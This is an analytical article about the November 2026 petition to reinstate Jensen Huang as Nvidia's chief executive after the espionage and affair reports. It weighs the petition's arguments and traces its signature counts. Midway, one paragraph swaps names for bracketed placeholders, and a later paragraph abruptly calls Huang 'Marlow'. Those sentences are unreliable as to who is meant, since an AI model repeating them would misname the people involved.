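# The "Stand with Jensen" petition to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, November 2026

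## What happened at Nvidia before the petition began?

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. "Stand with Jensen", an open letter to Nvidia's board, asked the directors to bring him back while an independent investigation went on. It gathered close to 200,000 signatures, by its own count. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

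Huang resigned exactly two weeks after the first newspaper report that a suspected Chinese intelligence source had become close to him. During those two weeks, anonymous officials, Nvidia's directors and Huang each said something different, and their statements are easy to confuse.

### Nvidia, Huang and the sale of chips to China

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had led it for 33 years. The company designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many small calculations at once. Engineers first used them to draw video game graphics, but they also turned out to suit training and running AI models. Nvidia's annual revenue grew nearly sevenfold in four years, according to an October 2025 New York Times article available as a repost in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. That growth had made Nvidia the world's most valuable publicly traded company.

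US officials fear that China could use advanced AI chips to develop weapons, watch dissidents and overtake the United States in AI. Both the Biden and Trump administrations imposed export controls, which limit sales of these chips to China and some other destinations. The controls directly affect Nvidia's business, and the company has argued its case at the highest levels of government. In 2025 the White House put on hold a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip after a dinner at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. One of the two unnamed sources for WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* said the change followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centers.

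By 2026 Huang was dealing with President Trump in person. In January he persuaded Trump to allow sales of advanced chips to China, with 25% of the profits going to the US government, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). The approval covered the H200 chip, but Semafor reported in May that Nvidia had sold none in China. Huang then joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute. In September he was a guest at the White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Trump also owned Nvidia shares.

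So anyone Huang confided in might have learned what Nvidia was building and what Trump planned to do about chip sales, both of which would have been valuable to the Chinese government.

### The first report, 29 October

The New York Times published the first report on Thursday 29 October. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) carried its opening lines the same morning. The Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing. It described her as a Chinese citizen, also known as Huang Le, and a top executive at a Singapore data center company. According to the newspaper, the officials had found that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang while they were watching her.

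According to the long extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), the reporters relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who spoke anonymously because the findings were classified. The reporters also spoke to other officials, industry executives and analysts. Nobody outside government could inspect the intelligence, so readers have to trust both that officials reached the conclusion and that they were right to reach it. The first is much easier to believe, because several people described the briefings and a newspaper can compare their accounts.

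The same officials had suspected Alice Huang of helping China evade the export controls before they concluded that she was reporting to Beijing. Her link to Nvidia's chief executive alarmed them partly because he knew Trump's thinking shortly before a presidential visit to China. According to the Times, it was unclear whether she had learned anything about Nvidia's own technology. The newspaper also reported that Trump had heard the findings about a year earlier and had chosen not to act on them because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and complicating trade relations with China.

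An Nvidia spokesperson responded immediately, saying that Huang met thousands of customer executives every year and that his dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected". The company added that such customers received ordinary business information and no trade secrets, and that it was confident the government would have told it about any real threat. The reply left open whether the two had any personal relationship. On Friday 30 October, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called the reports baseless and "purely slanderous smears against China". Alice Huang did not respond to ABC News's request for comment.

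### Megaspeed and the missing proof about chips

The Singapore company was Megaspeed, a cloud provider that rents out access to advanced Nvidia GPUs (ChinaTechNews, *What Is Megaspeed?*, 2026). It had been under suspicion for at least a year before anyone outside government connected it with Huang's private life. In October 2025 Singapore's police told the New York Times that they were investigating Megaspeed for breaches of local law, but did not say which breaches.

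A company like this could give a Chinese customer the use of restricted chips by shipping them on to China, which the export controls exist to prevent, or by leaving them where they are and renting them out over the internet. Chinese firms were increasingly interested in renting in November 2026, and Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had reported a rush to rent Nvidia capacity abroad. The most damaging allegation against Megaspeed concerned physical shipments. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* described the company as accused of smuggling AI chips worth $2 billion.

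The most concrete figures come from customs records that Bloomberg analyzed, which show that at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, roughly 136,000 GPUs, reached Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, a blog post calling for Huang to go, cites these figures along with a claim by Culper Research, an activist short seller, that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had financed Megaspeed. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper had a reason to present its findings in the worst light. However, Dubitsky adds that the Financial Times later confirmed a loan from Alibaba's Singapore arm to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

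The claim that Chinese money backed Megaspeed therefore looks fairly well supported. The claim that the chips were shipped to China looks weaker on this evidence, because a record of chips arriving in Malaysia doesn't show whether they left again. The blogger Dubitsky also infers that Huang likely knowingly enabled Chinese access to the chips, but neither the customs figures nor the loan is evidence of what Huang knew.

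Megaspeed denied the reports. On 15 November it said that Alice Huang had left in 2025 and no longer had any role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026). The company gave the date of her departure as 30 August 2025. If that is right, she had been gone for more than a year when the Times described her as one of its top executives. Her departure would not contradict the intelligence claim, which is about what she did and whom she knew. Officials had presented that claim to Trump around autumn 2025.

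Megaspeed disclosed its internal inquiry in October, when it told the New York Times, for the newspaper's first report, that it had hired outside counsel to investigate and had notified the US government. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), following CNBC, wrongly presents the inquiry as news of 15 November. In mid-November, the company added the date of Huang's departure and a firmer denial, saying the reports' assertions were "not supported by verifiable evidence".

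### The second report and Huang's admission, 6 to 8 November

For eight days, the public allegation was of a close relationship. On Friday 6 November, the Financial Times reported that the US government believed the relationship had been romantic, and that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, had recruited the woman as a spy. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang admits to affair* (Sevastopulo, 2026), the newspaper's follow-up, confirms the date. The claim about the relationship reportedly came from a US intelligence memo. Sam noted in *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship* that no public evidence had established the alleged espionage operation and that Beijing dismissed the allegations as "groundless speculation".

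The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips* reports that after the story appeared, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked Huang whether it was true. That he had to ask suggests that Nvidia had not questioned Huang closely about the relationship before it issued its reply the previous week, which referred to routine customer meetings.

Huang wrote to all employees on Sunday 8 November, and the company published the email the same day as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. In it he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologized to his family and colleagues, and took full responsibility. He did not name Alice Huang or anyone else. News reports read the email as confirming the relationship that the Financial Times had described, which is a natural reading given the timing, but the identification was theirs.

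Huang neither admitted the espionage allegations nor disputed them in detail. He wrote that he supported the board's investigation, would cooperate fully, and was committed to protecting Nvidia and American national security. Huang himself had confirmed the infidelity, but the claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence still rested on unnamed officials and documents the public could not read. The Times headline and Nvidia's directors both described him as the target of the alleged operation, without saying that he gave anything away.

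### The board opens an investigation, 8 to 10 November

On the same Sunday, the directors announced the independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors, who are not part of Nvidia's management, would oversee it with help from outside counsel. In its published statement, the board said it had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". It promised to examine all available information and expressed confidence in Huang and his leadership team.

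Supporters of Huang could point to that sentence, but it records what the board thought before its investigators had started work. The statement also went out in the name of the whole board, on which Huang still had a seat, rather than the independent directors who were to oversee the inquiry. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) argued that by vouching for him first, the directors had cast doubt on their independence. The criticism has some force, because the board could have declined to comment on the likely result. However, "no reason to believe" is a narrow phrase that leaves room for reasons to turn up later. Nvidia also had an obvious interest in preventing panic before the markets opened on Monday, since so many governments and customers depend on its chips.

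On Tuesday 10 November, the independent directors announced in a one-sentence statement released by Nvidia that they had retained Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Kim had served as acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office for Manhattan. The directors set no deadline in the statement and did not promise to publish the findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, pointed out that the board then had no chair and the company had no compliance chief, so two of the posts that would be expected to handle such a matter were empty.

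That evening the New York Times reported another relationship, this one with an employee who reported directly to Huang. Later reports concerned two employees. After returning to office, Huang acknowledged to staff that his affairs had violated the company's code of conduct, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang apologises to staff* (2026). Unlike the spying allegations, these reports raised a question the board could judge without classified evidence, namely whether a chief executive had broken company rules with a subordinate. But the investigation the board had announced two days earlier, to be led by Kim, was into the foreign intelligence effort.

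Congress had also begun to ask questions. By 11 November, the chairs of House committees had proposed a briefing for 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026). Lawmakers wanted to hear about Huang's contacts and the security of Nvidia's chips. On 25 November, after Huang had resigned, Dina (2026) reported in *‘I made some terrible mistakes’* that hearings would take place the following week.

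### The resignation, 11 and 12 November

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on Wednesday 11 November, according to the company filing described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). The board had expressed confidence in him three days earlier. He stepped down as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Nvidia announced the resignation on Thursday 12 November, which most accounts give as the date of his departure.

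Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its filing or press release. The release, *NVIDIA Announces CEO Transition*, warmly thanks Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" but doesn't mention the affair, the employees or the investigation. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) tied the resignation to two weeks of scandal, and the two were probably connected. But the company did not disclose which reports had mattered most, or whether Huang or his fellow directors had first suggested that he resign. Nvidia said that Huang had resigned, though the petition would later claim that he had been removed.

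Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, a post she had held since September 2013. Before joining Nvidia, she had spent nearly 25 years in finance jobs at technology companies, including Cisco and Microsoft. Her first public test would come soon, because Nvidia kept its plan to report quarterly results on Tuesday 17 November.

The board also appointed the first chair in the company's history, Harvey Jones, a technology investor and former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. YAC News reported that Jones already sat on the board committees that handle investigations like the one Kim was conducting. Jones said the board had full confidence in Kress and her team and expected product plans and customer commitments to continue without interruption. The directors then began searching for a permanent chief executive inside and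 outside the company. They did not mention a possible return by Huang.

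## What did the petition ask for, and how did it describe the affair and the spying allegations?

The directors were looking for a new chief executive, but the organizers of "Stand with Jensen" wanted them to reinstate Huang. Their open letter was online by 13 November, the day after Nvidia announced his resignation. Pearl (2026), in *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement*, quoted the website's headline demand, "We demand the NVIDIA Board Bring Jensen Back." The organizers were more careful in the letter itself, where they attached a condition to their main request and did not declare Huang innocent.

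### The three requests

The organizers first asked the board to "bring Jensen back while an independent investigation establishes the facts", according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026). Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the letter did not require the board to reinstate Huang if it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests.

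Under that condition, the directors could have satisfied the organizers without giving Huang his job back, by showing why Nvidia was better off without him. Fathima Zahra H, in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*, summarized the request as a choice between reinstating Huang and giving an evidence-based reason for his exit. According to Pearl, an organizer similarly told Business Insider that they wanted a "clear, evidence-based explanation" of how any removal served Nvidia. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* omitted the condition and described the request as one for immediate reinstatement.

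The organizers also wanted the board to disclose the scope, independence and expected timeline of the investigation, and to let Huang respond before it made a final decision. Fathima Zahra H described this as a request to launch an investigation, but the board had already opened one on 8 November, so Evertiq's version fits the facts better. The request for disclosure addressed a gap, because the directors had announced no deadline for Joon Kim's investigation and outsiders could not tell whether he would also look at the relationships with employees.

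The words "final decision" are odd in this request because Huang had already given up all his posts and the board was looking for a permanent successor. The directors could reasonably have replied that the final decision had already been made. The organizers were in effect asking them to treat the resignation as provisional.

The petition's last request was for a public explanation of the board's concerns and the evidence behind them. The directors could fairly easily have said whether they were worried about the company's code of conduct, the spying allegations or both, but they were never likely to publish all the evidence. The intelligence was classified, and the directors may never have seen it. Evidence about the employees would have exposed people with a much stronger claim to privacy than a famous chief executive. The directors also had lawsuits to think about, since at least one law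 firm was trying to start a class action for shareholders. Political Wire's *The Jensen Huang Saga Is Short On Answers* (2026) quotes Axios as writing, even after the reinstatement, that nobody outside knew why the board had parted with Huang or why it had taken him back.

### What the organizers wrote about the affair and the alleged spying

According to Evertiq, the organizers accepted that Huang had had a relationship with the woman at the center of the reports. They would have struggled to defend the affair, because Huang himself had written that there was "no excuse" for it in the message Nvidia published on 8 November. They complained that nobody had shown them any evidence that the woman was working for a foreign intelligence service.

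The organizers said only that they had seen no evidence that Alice Huang was a spy, not that none existed. Almost anyone outside the US government could truthfully have said the same. The public rarely sees evidence from surveillance, whether it is strong or weak, so the organizers' not having seen any reveals very little about whether she was a spy. It matters more to whether the directors could publicly justify acting on the allegation.

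The letter's central sentence, as Evertiq quoted it, was "Suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership." "Suspicion" is a fair word for the spying allegations, which remain unproven. "Association" seems to refer to Huang's connection with Alice Huang. It is a very mild word for an affair, and it also suggests guilt by association.

Part of the case against Huang, however, concerned his own conduct, rather than suspicion or association, because he had given colleagues a false answer. *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, states that Huang had been denying any infidelity since late 2025, when someone questioned him internally, before Nvidia's general counsel confronted him in November. In one of his last interviews before he resigned, Huang had also told Bloomberg that his dealings with Alice Huang were "completely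 normal".

The word "alone" also leaves open whether suspicion might be enough when combined with something else, such as the reports about two employees, which were already out by the time people were signing. Evertiq's summary of the letter doesn't mention those reports. If the organizers did leave them out, they answered the allegation that was hardest to prove but not one that the directors could check themselves.

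The organizers expected to be accused of wanting special treatment for a founder. They conceded that "thirty-three years of leadership do not place anyone above accountability", as quoted by Fathima Zahra H, but argued that accountability requires evidence and a fair hearing. If they meant this as a general principle, it would equally protect a chief executive who had served three years. But they also thanked Huang in the letter and wrote that he had "poured his heart and soul into building NVIDIA", which has no bearing on whether he had a fair hearing. Perhaps they meant that long service makes a wrong decision more harmful but doesn't lower the standard of conduct.

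Two investors, Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, connected service and fairness more openly in a separate letter to the board on 13 November, writing that Nvidia's founder had "earned the right for a deliberate process". The petition's principle is better, because a fair hearing isn't much protection if people have to earn it first.

The organizer who spoke to Business Insider said that the campaign neither regarded the spying allegations as "proven facts" nor assumed what the investigation would find, as Pearl reported. The letter is consistent with the first claim, but the second is harder to reconcile with the campaign's tone. Although a campaign can ask for someone's interim return without predicting the findings, the thanks, the headline demand and the name "Stand with Jensen" all encouraged people to take Huang's side before the facts were known. Pearl described the movement as an attempt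 to "exonerate" him, which goes further than anything the organizers said, though I suspect many signers did see it that way.

### "Due process, not mob justice"

TechRadar took its headline from the campaign's slogan, "Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice". In American constitutional law, the government must give people due process before it takes away their liberty or property. This usually includes notice of the charge, a chance to answer it and an impartial decision-maker. That law doesn't bind Nvidia, a private company, so the organizers were making a moral claim. The claim is reasonable, since few people would want to lose their job over what anonymous officials had told reporters.

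The slogan "mob justice" has less support. The "mob" could have meant journalists, online critics, members of Congress or the directors. But the directors accepted the resignation, and Bloomberg described the board as dominated by Huang's long-time investors, business partners and friends. They had been reluctant to act on the first reports, or even to comment on them, so any bias on the board probably favored Huang.

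A stronger complaint is that friendly directors gave in to outside pressure. They expressed confidence in Huang on 8 November, then accepted his resignation three days later, after another damaging newspaper report. *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's market value had meanwhile fallen by $600 billion. Pressure could explain why the directors changed their minds, but so could new information, because the latest report was about a subordinate.

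The management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and three co-authors rejected the mob framing in Fortune. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (listed under its fourth author as George, 2026) argued that the board had finally recognized a national security problem it had neglected. Whether or not that is true, directors can act quickly for good reasons, which the slogan doesn't allow for.

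### The argument step by step

The organizers did not set out their case formally, but their requests and the quoted passages add up to roughly this argument:

1. The board forced Huang out because officials suspected that a woman he had had an affair with was a Chinese spy.
2. Nobody has publicly produced evidence for that suspicion.
3. Suspicion or association alone is not enough to end a chief executive's leadership.
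4. Huang did not get a fair hearing before he lost his job.
5. A company that ends someone's leadership without good grounds or a fair hearing should restore that person while it establishes the facts, unless it can show that the person's absence serves the company.
6. Therefore the board should reinstate Huang during the investigation, unless it can show that his absence serves Nvidia.

The petition's conclusion follows if its premises are true, but the organizers left an important premise unstated, that people who are treated unfairly should get their jobs back. Someone could agree that the board had treated Huang unfairly and still think it owed him a proper hearing or an apology, not his old job.

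The weakest part of the petition's argument is its claim about why Huang left. Nvidia gave no reason, and the order of events suggests that the spying allegations were not the only one. The directors stood by Huang after the Financial Times report and his admission of the affair. According to Bloomberg, they acted quickly only after the New York Times reported the relationship with an employee. If the Times report was decisive, the lack of public evidence of espionage had little bearing on his departure.

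George and his co-authors argued that [the chief executive]'s reported affairs with subordinates and [the company]'s record on export controls counted against him whether or not [the accused person] was a spy. [The company]'s code of conduct lists personal relationships as a possible conflict of interest, and they noted that the boards of McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé had removed chief executives over relationships with employees.

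The objection is a good one, but it also reflects badly on Nvidia's board. Huang's supporters may have been arguing against the wrong explanation because the directors had never given the actual reason for his departure. Even people who opposed his return had grounds to support the request for an explanation.

### Was Huang removed, or did he resign?

News organizations differed in how firmly they reported the organizers' claim that Huang was forced out. CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO draws thousands* quoted them as arguing that he "may have been forced out without due process", without even a few days to make his case. Evertiq reported a fear that the board had removed him, and Fathima Zahra H's article reported a plain assertion that it had.

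Nvidia recorded Huang's departure as a resignation in its filing, and the board's chair, Harvey Jones, reportedly said that the directors had accepted it unanimously, according to Kanchwala in *'I Love Our Country & Nvidia'*. On this account, the board did not formally remove him.

News reports describe that night differently. Stanciuc wrote that the directors met late on Wednesday 11 November to consider removing Huang, after the Wall Street Journal had reported that they were preparing to fire him. He resigned before a vote to remove him, according to AppleInsider's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in disgrace* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the directors left him no choice. These reports may share some unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, but they agree with each other and Nvidia's brief announcement doesn't contradict them. Sunny K S's article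 reported a resignation under the title *Jensen Huang Is Out at Nvidia. How do you fire a founder?*

"Forced out" is probably accurate, but "removed" is wrong as a description of the formal act, because Huang resigned. The difference matters less because American courts sometimes treat a resignation under threat of dismissal as a dismissal, and a late-night choice between the two gave him little chance to be heard. Still, by resigning, he gave up the chance to make the directors vote. Bloomberg reported that he had fought for weeks to keep his job and then stopped.

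The complaint that Huang had too little time is weaker for the spying allegations than for the first report about an employee. He had 13 days to answer the spying allegations between the first newspaper report and his resignation, and in that time he gave an interview and wrote to the whole company. He had only about a day to respond to the report about an employee. Kim had also been in place for just a day, so the directors cannot have been acting on any findings from his investigation.

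### Who should have had to prove what?

The organizers put the burden of proof on the board, which had to justify Huang's absence or bring him back. There is a good argument for this, because no document or witness could have proved that Huang had let nothing useful slip to anyone. Requiring him to clear his name completely before returning would have kept him out permanently.

The argument on the other side is that American boards can normally dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, and they would neglect it if they kept a leader they no longer trusted merely because they could not prove a charge to a court's standard.

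Anyone who accuses Marlow of betraying secrets or knowingly helping China should have to prove it, and nobody had done so in public. But he had admitted an affair after months of denying it, and officials considered the woman a security risk. It was therefore fair to expect him to win back the directors' trust before they restored his authority.

The directors had to judge whether Nvidia was better off without him, and "best interests" was a sensible test for the organizers to choose. The board could have tried to meet it without any evidence of spying, by arguing that the relationships with employees or the denials outweighed what Nvidia stood to lose. The organizers wrote as though the decision depended on proof of espionage, but their request did not require it.

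### Could suspicion justify a suspension?

The letter's central sentence was about "ending" Huang's leadership. Suspending him would have been a smaller step and required less evidence. Employers often put staff on leave while they investigate a complaint, without deciding that it is true. The US government is stricter still with security clearances, resolving doubts in favor of national security because a leak can't be undone.

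Huang knew Nvidia's product plans and had discussed chip sales with the president. If an intelligence service had got close to him, investigators would have wanted to know how before he returned to those conversations. A credible official suspicion was therefore enough to justify temporarily keeping him away from sensitive decisions, but not to conclude that he had done anything wrong.

But this reasoning doesn't justify everything the board did. The directors accepted Huang's complete departure when Kim had barely started. If the spying allegations had been the only concern, a leave of absence with Colette Kress in charge would have protected the company and left the decision open. The organizers passed over that option too. They could have proposed that Huang return while staying out of the investigation, sales to China and export policy, but Evertiq's list of their requests contains no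 such limits.

### The parody and the best reply to it

Anonymous critics made the sharpest case against the petition in *Fuck This Bullshit*, a parody of the campaign's website. They wrote it before Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November and left placeholders for their contact details. The parody makes a serious argument. Due process, the parodists wrote, means investigating and then deciding, so reinstating Huang before establishing the facts would be "the same two steps in the wrong order". The page doesn't show how many people opposed his return.

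Critics also correctly wrote that the petitioners had not seen the evidence because the investigation was unfinished, and that this was no reason to reinstate Huang. They argued that a board is doing its job when it questions its chief executive, and that the real mob was the six-figure crowd with a hashtag. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, though signing a letter is not mob justice either.

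The objection about the order of steps is flawed. The parodists themselves counted one resignation accepted and no investigations finished, which was exactly the petitioners' complaint. If due process means investigating before deciding, directors who push out a chief executive three days after opening an inquiry have also got the order wrong. The parodists could reply that Huang resigned, so the board decided nothing, but this relies on the formal record and ignores the reports that he had no choice.

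The petitioners' best reply is that an interim return would not prejudge Kim's findings. Courts release many defendants before trial without acquitting them. The directors could have reinstated Huang and still dismissed him on the day Kim reported, but appointing a new permanent chief executive would have made it very hard for him to come back even if Kim had cleared him. There is good reason to choose the course that is easier to reverse when the facts are uncertain.

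This answers the charge of prejudgment, but an interim return could still do harm. Judges can refuse bail when they think a defendant will interfere with witnesses, and a chief executive has unusual power over potential witnesses. Bloomberg reported that around 60 executives answered directly to Huang and that he took an interest in the pay of even junior staff. Kim might have needed some of those people to speak frankly about their boss, and they could have been guarded even if Huang threatened no one.

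The request to reinstate Huang was therefore in tension with the request for an independent investigation. Keeping him out was also no harder to reverse in the short term than bringing him back, since the board reinstated him on 23 November, saying that his return posed "no national security risk" (Parent and Hannah, 2026, *When a CEO becomes too big to fire, who holds them accountable?*). While Kim was still at work, the petitioners had a much stronger case for a return that kept Huang away from the investigation and from decisions about China than for the unrestricted return they requested.

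## Who organized and signed the petition, and how reliable is the count?

The organizers of "Stand with Jensen," who wanted a public explanation from Nvidia's directors, did not publish their names. They ran the website, displayed the signature count and decided which signatures to delete. Almost everything outsiders know about the petition's support therefore comes from the campaign itself, which had an interest in making that support look large.

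### The organizers

According to Evertiq, the campaign called itself an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and denied that Nvidia or Huang had endorsed it. Fathima Zahra H described the website as volunteer-run.

Business Insider interviewed one organizer, and Pearl relays part of the interview without giving the person's name or connection to Nvidia. No news organization appears to have identified the organizers since. They did not come forward even after the board met their demand, when they presumably had less to fear.

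Employees had reason to stay anonymous, since publicly challenging their own board could damage their careers. Shareholders had less reason, and the investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker signed their own letter to the board by name. Anonymity also made it impossible to check the organizers for conflicts of interest. An organizer who had bought Nvidia shares after the price fell, for example, could have profited by raising hopes of Huang's return. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not rule it out.

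The organizers also ran an account on X, which they used to recruit signers and, later, to answer complaints about fake names. On 14 November they told followers that theirs was the letter Elon Musk had signed and asked them to consider signing it too.

The campaign is easily confused with an earlier appeal inside Nvidia. Before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer posted in the company's internal "suggestion box", urging the directors to consider what employees thought before they acted. The post had drawn more than 1,600 comments by 13 November, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). Despite that title, the excerpt covers the internal post and other staff messages but doesn't mention the public website. The engineer may have had nothing to do with "Stand with Jensen".

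### The prominent signers

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was the best-known person on the list. Pearl also found these names on the website:

- Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the video game company Epic Games
- Travis Kalanick, the Uber co-founder, who now runs a company called Atoms
- Steve Chen, a co-founder of YouTube
- Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator
- Gavin Baker, the investor who had already written to the board with Gerstner

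Fathima Zahra H also names Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, and Yi He, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Many of these people run or fund companies that need AI chips, so they were not representative of the public.

Reporters disagreed about whether Musk had confirmed his signature. Evertiq took his post of 13 November as confirmation, but EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang's Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026) pointed out that he had only written that he intended to sign a petition, without naming this one. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* also said it was unclear which petition he meant. He probably did sign this one, because the organizers announced his signature the day after his post on X, which he owns and uses frequently, and he could easily have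 corrected them.

The evidence for the other famous names is similar. The organizers did not verify signers' titles, so anybody could have signed as Tim Sweeney. But a false signature in a well-known executive's name would probably have been exposed during several days of international coverage, because reporters could easily have contacted the executive, who could easily have denied signing.

MIT Technology Review found a significant group of senior people on the list from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also found several influential Nvidia researchers. The researchers' names matter more to the petition's credibility than the billionaires' names do, because colleagues would recognize them and notice an impostor. They are good evidence that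 some real employees signed, but they don't show how many.

### How the count grew

The letter began circulating on social media on Friday 13 November. Within a day, news organizations around the world were reporting the total, all taking it from the counter on the campaign's website. Several published similar figures, but these confirm only what the website displayed, not how many people had signed. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the count.

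Some reports also gave outdated numbers. MIT Technology Review reported more than 115,000 signatures for Monday 16 November, although the counter had passed that number on Saturday. Tom's Hardware printed both 91,000 and 130,000 in one article, apparently for the same petition, and the lower figure was probably left over from an earlier draft. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported more than 110,000 on Saturday evening, when the counter was already higher.

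Most outlets rounded the total. The exact readings come from Pearl and from The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang's reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026). For Monday morning there are figures from CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* and from Lilly (2026), in *Call It A Comeback?*, an article for the technology site HotHardware. The latest dated total is in IBTimes UK's *Tech Billionaires Suspect Possible Plot Behind Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit* (2026), which appeared nearly twelve hours before Nvidia was due to announce its quarterly results. Without the figures that were clearly out of date, the count grew like this:

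| Date of report | Total on the website | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November, early reports | more than 43,000 | Fathima Zahra H |
| 14 November, morning | just under 100,000 | New York Times, cited by Inquisitr |
| 14 November, afternoon | more than 115,000 | TechCrunch, cited by Inquisitr |
| 15 November, early | 133,326 | The New Indian Express |
| 15 November, afternoon | 154,671 | Pearl |
| 16 November, morning | more than 170,000 | CBS News |
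| 16 November | more than 178,000 | Reuters, cited by EconoTimes |
| 16 November, morning | more than 179,000 | Lilly |
| 17 November, morning | more than 185,000 | IBTimes UK |

The petition grew fastest on the Saturday, after Musk's post. His support and the news coverage probably both brought in many signers, but the count was recorded too infrequently to separate their effects.

By Tuesday the campaign seemed to be slowing. The signature count rose by more than 24,000 between Sunday afternoon and Monday morning, but by only about 6,000 over a similar period ending early Tuesday. Part of the drop may not be real, since IBTimes UK could have used a count that was several hours old.

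The figure of close to 200,000 is harder to trace. No dated report seems to give a count above 185,000, so the larger number may come from a later look at the website or from rounding up. It is plausible as a later total, since at the pace of 16 and 17 November the counter would have approached 200,000 around 19 November, four days before the board reinstated Huang. But "more than 185,000 by 17 November" is the safer figure. It also reflects what the directors could have known that day, when they announced that they did not intend to bring him back.

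### Employees, shareholders and other supporters

The website asked signers to describe their connection to Nvidia and published a running total for each category. Two reports give the full breakdown, the first by Fathima Zahra H and the second by The New Indian Express:

| Self-reported signer category | 14 November | 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 2,980 (7%) | 6,667 (5%) |
| Former employees | 454 (1%) | 1,251 (1%) |
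| Shareholders | 24,097 (56%) | 72,265 (54%) |
| Other supporters | 15,517 (36%) | 53,143 (40%) |
| Total | 43,048 | 133,326 |

People who signed as current employees made up a larger share of the early signers than of the later ones. The letter may have started among people close to the company and then spread to the general public. But early enthusiasts may also have chosen the most impressive label, so the pattern doesn't establish whether the labels were true.

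The campaign emphasized its employee numbers most. On Sunday 15 November its website listed more than 7,500 current employees, and the organizers estimated that about 18% of Nvidia's roughly 42,000 staff had signed. Their arithmetic is right, since 7,500 is 17.9% of 42,000. By Monday morning CBS News reported almost 9,000, which would be about 21%.

Reuters reported more than 8,400 employees among 178,000 signers on the same day, while a CBS News update that morning had more than 8,800 employees in a smaller total. EconoTimes noted the mismatch and explained that the two newsrooms had not given a common time for their counts. Reuters may have combined a new total with an older employee count. The organizers may also have deleted several hundred false employee signatures between the two counts, which would suggest that the moderation was working but that the earlier employee numbers were too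 high.

Shareholders were the largest category throughout. On Sunday afternoon, Pearl recorded 81,893 shareholders out of 154,671 signers, or 53%. In both full breakdowns the categories add up exactly to the total, so the website counted each signer in only one category. Many employees own Nvidia stock, and any who signed as employees were not counted as shareholders. The true proportion of shareholders could therefore be higher, even if every label was accurate.

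The number of shareholders who signed is a poor measure of how much of the company they own. Shareholders vote by the share, and large funds hold much of the stock in companies of Nvidia's size. Baker, who manages an investment firm with a stake in Nvidia, counted as one signature, the same as someone with a single share.

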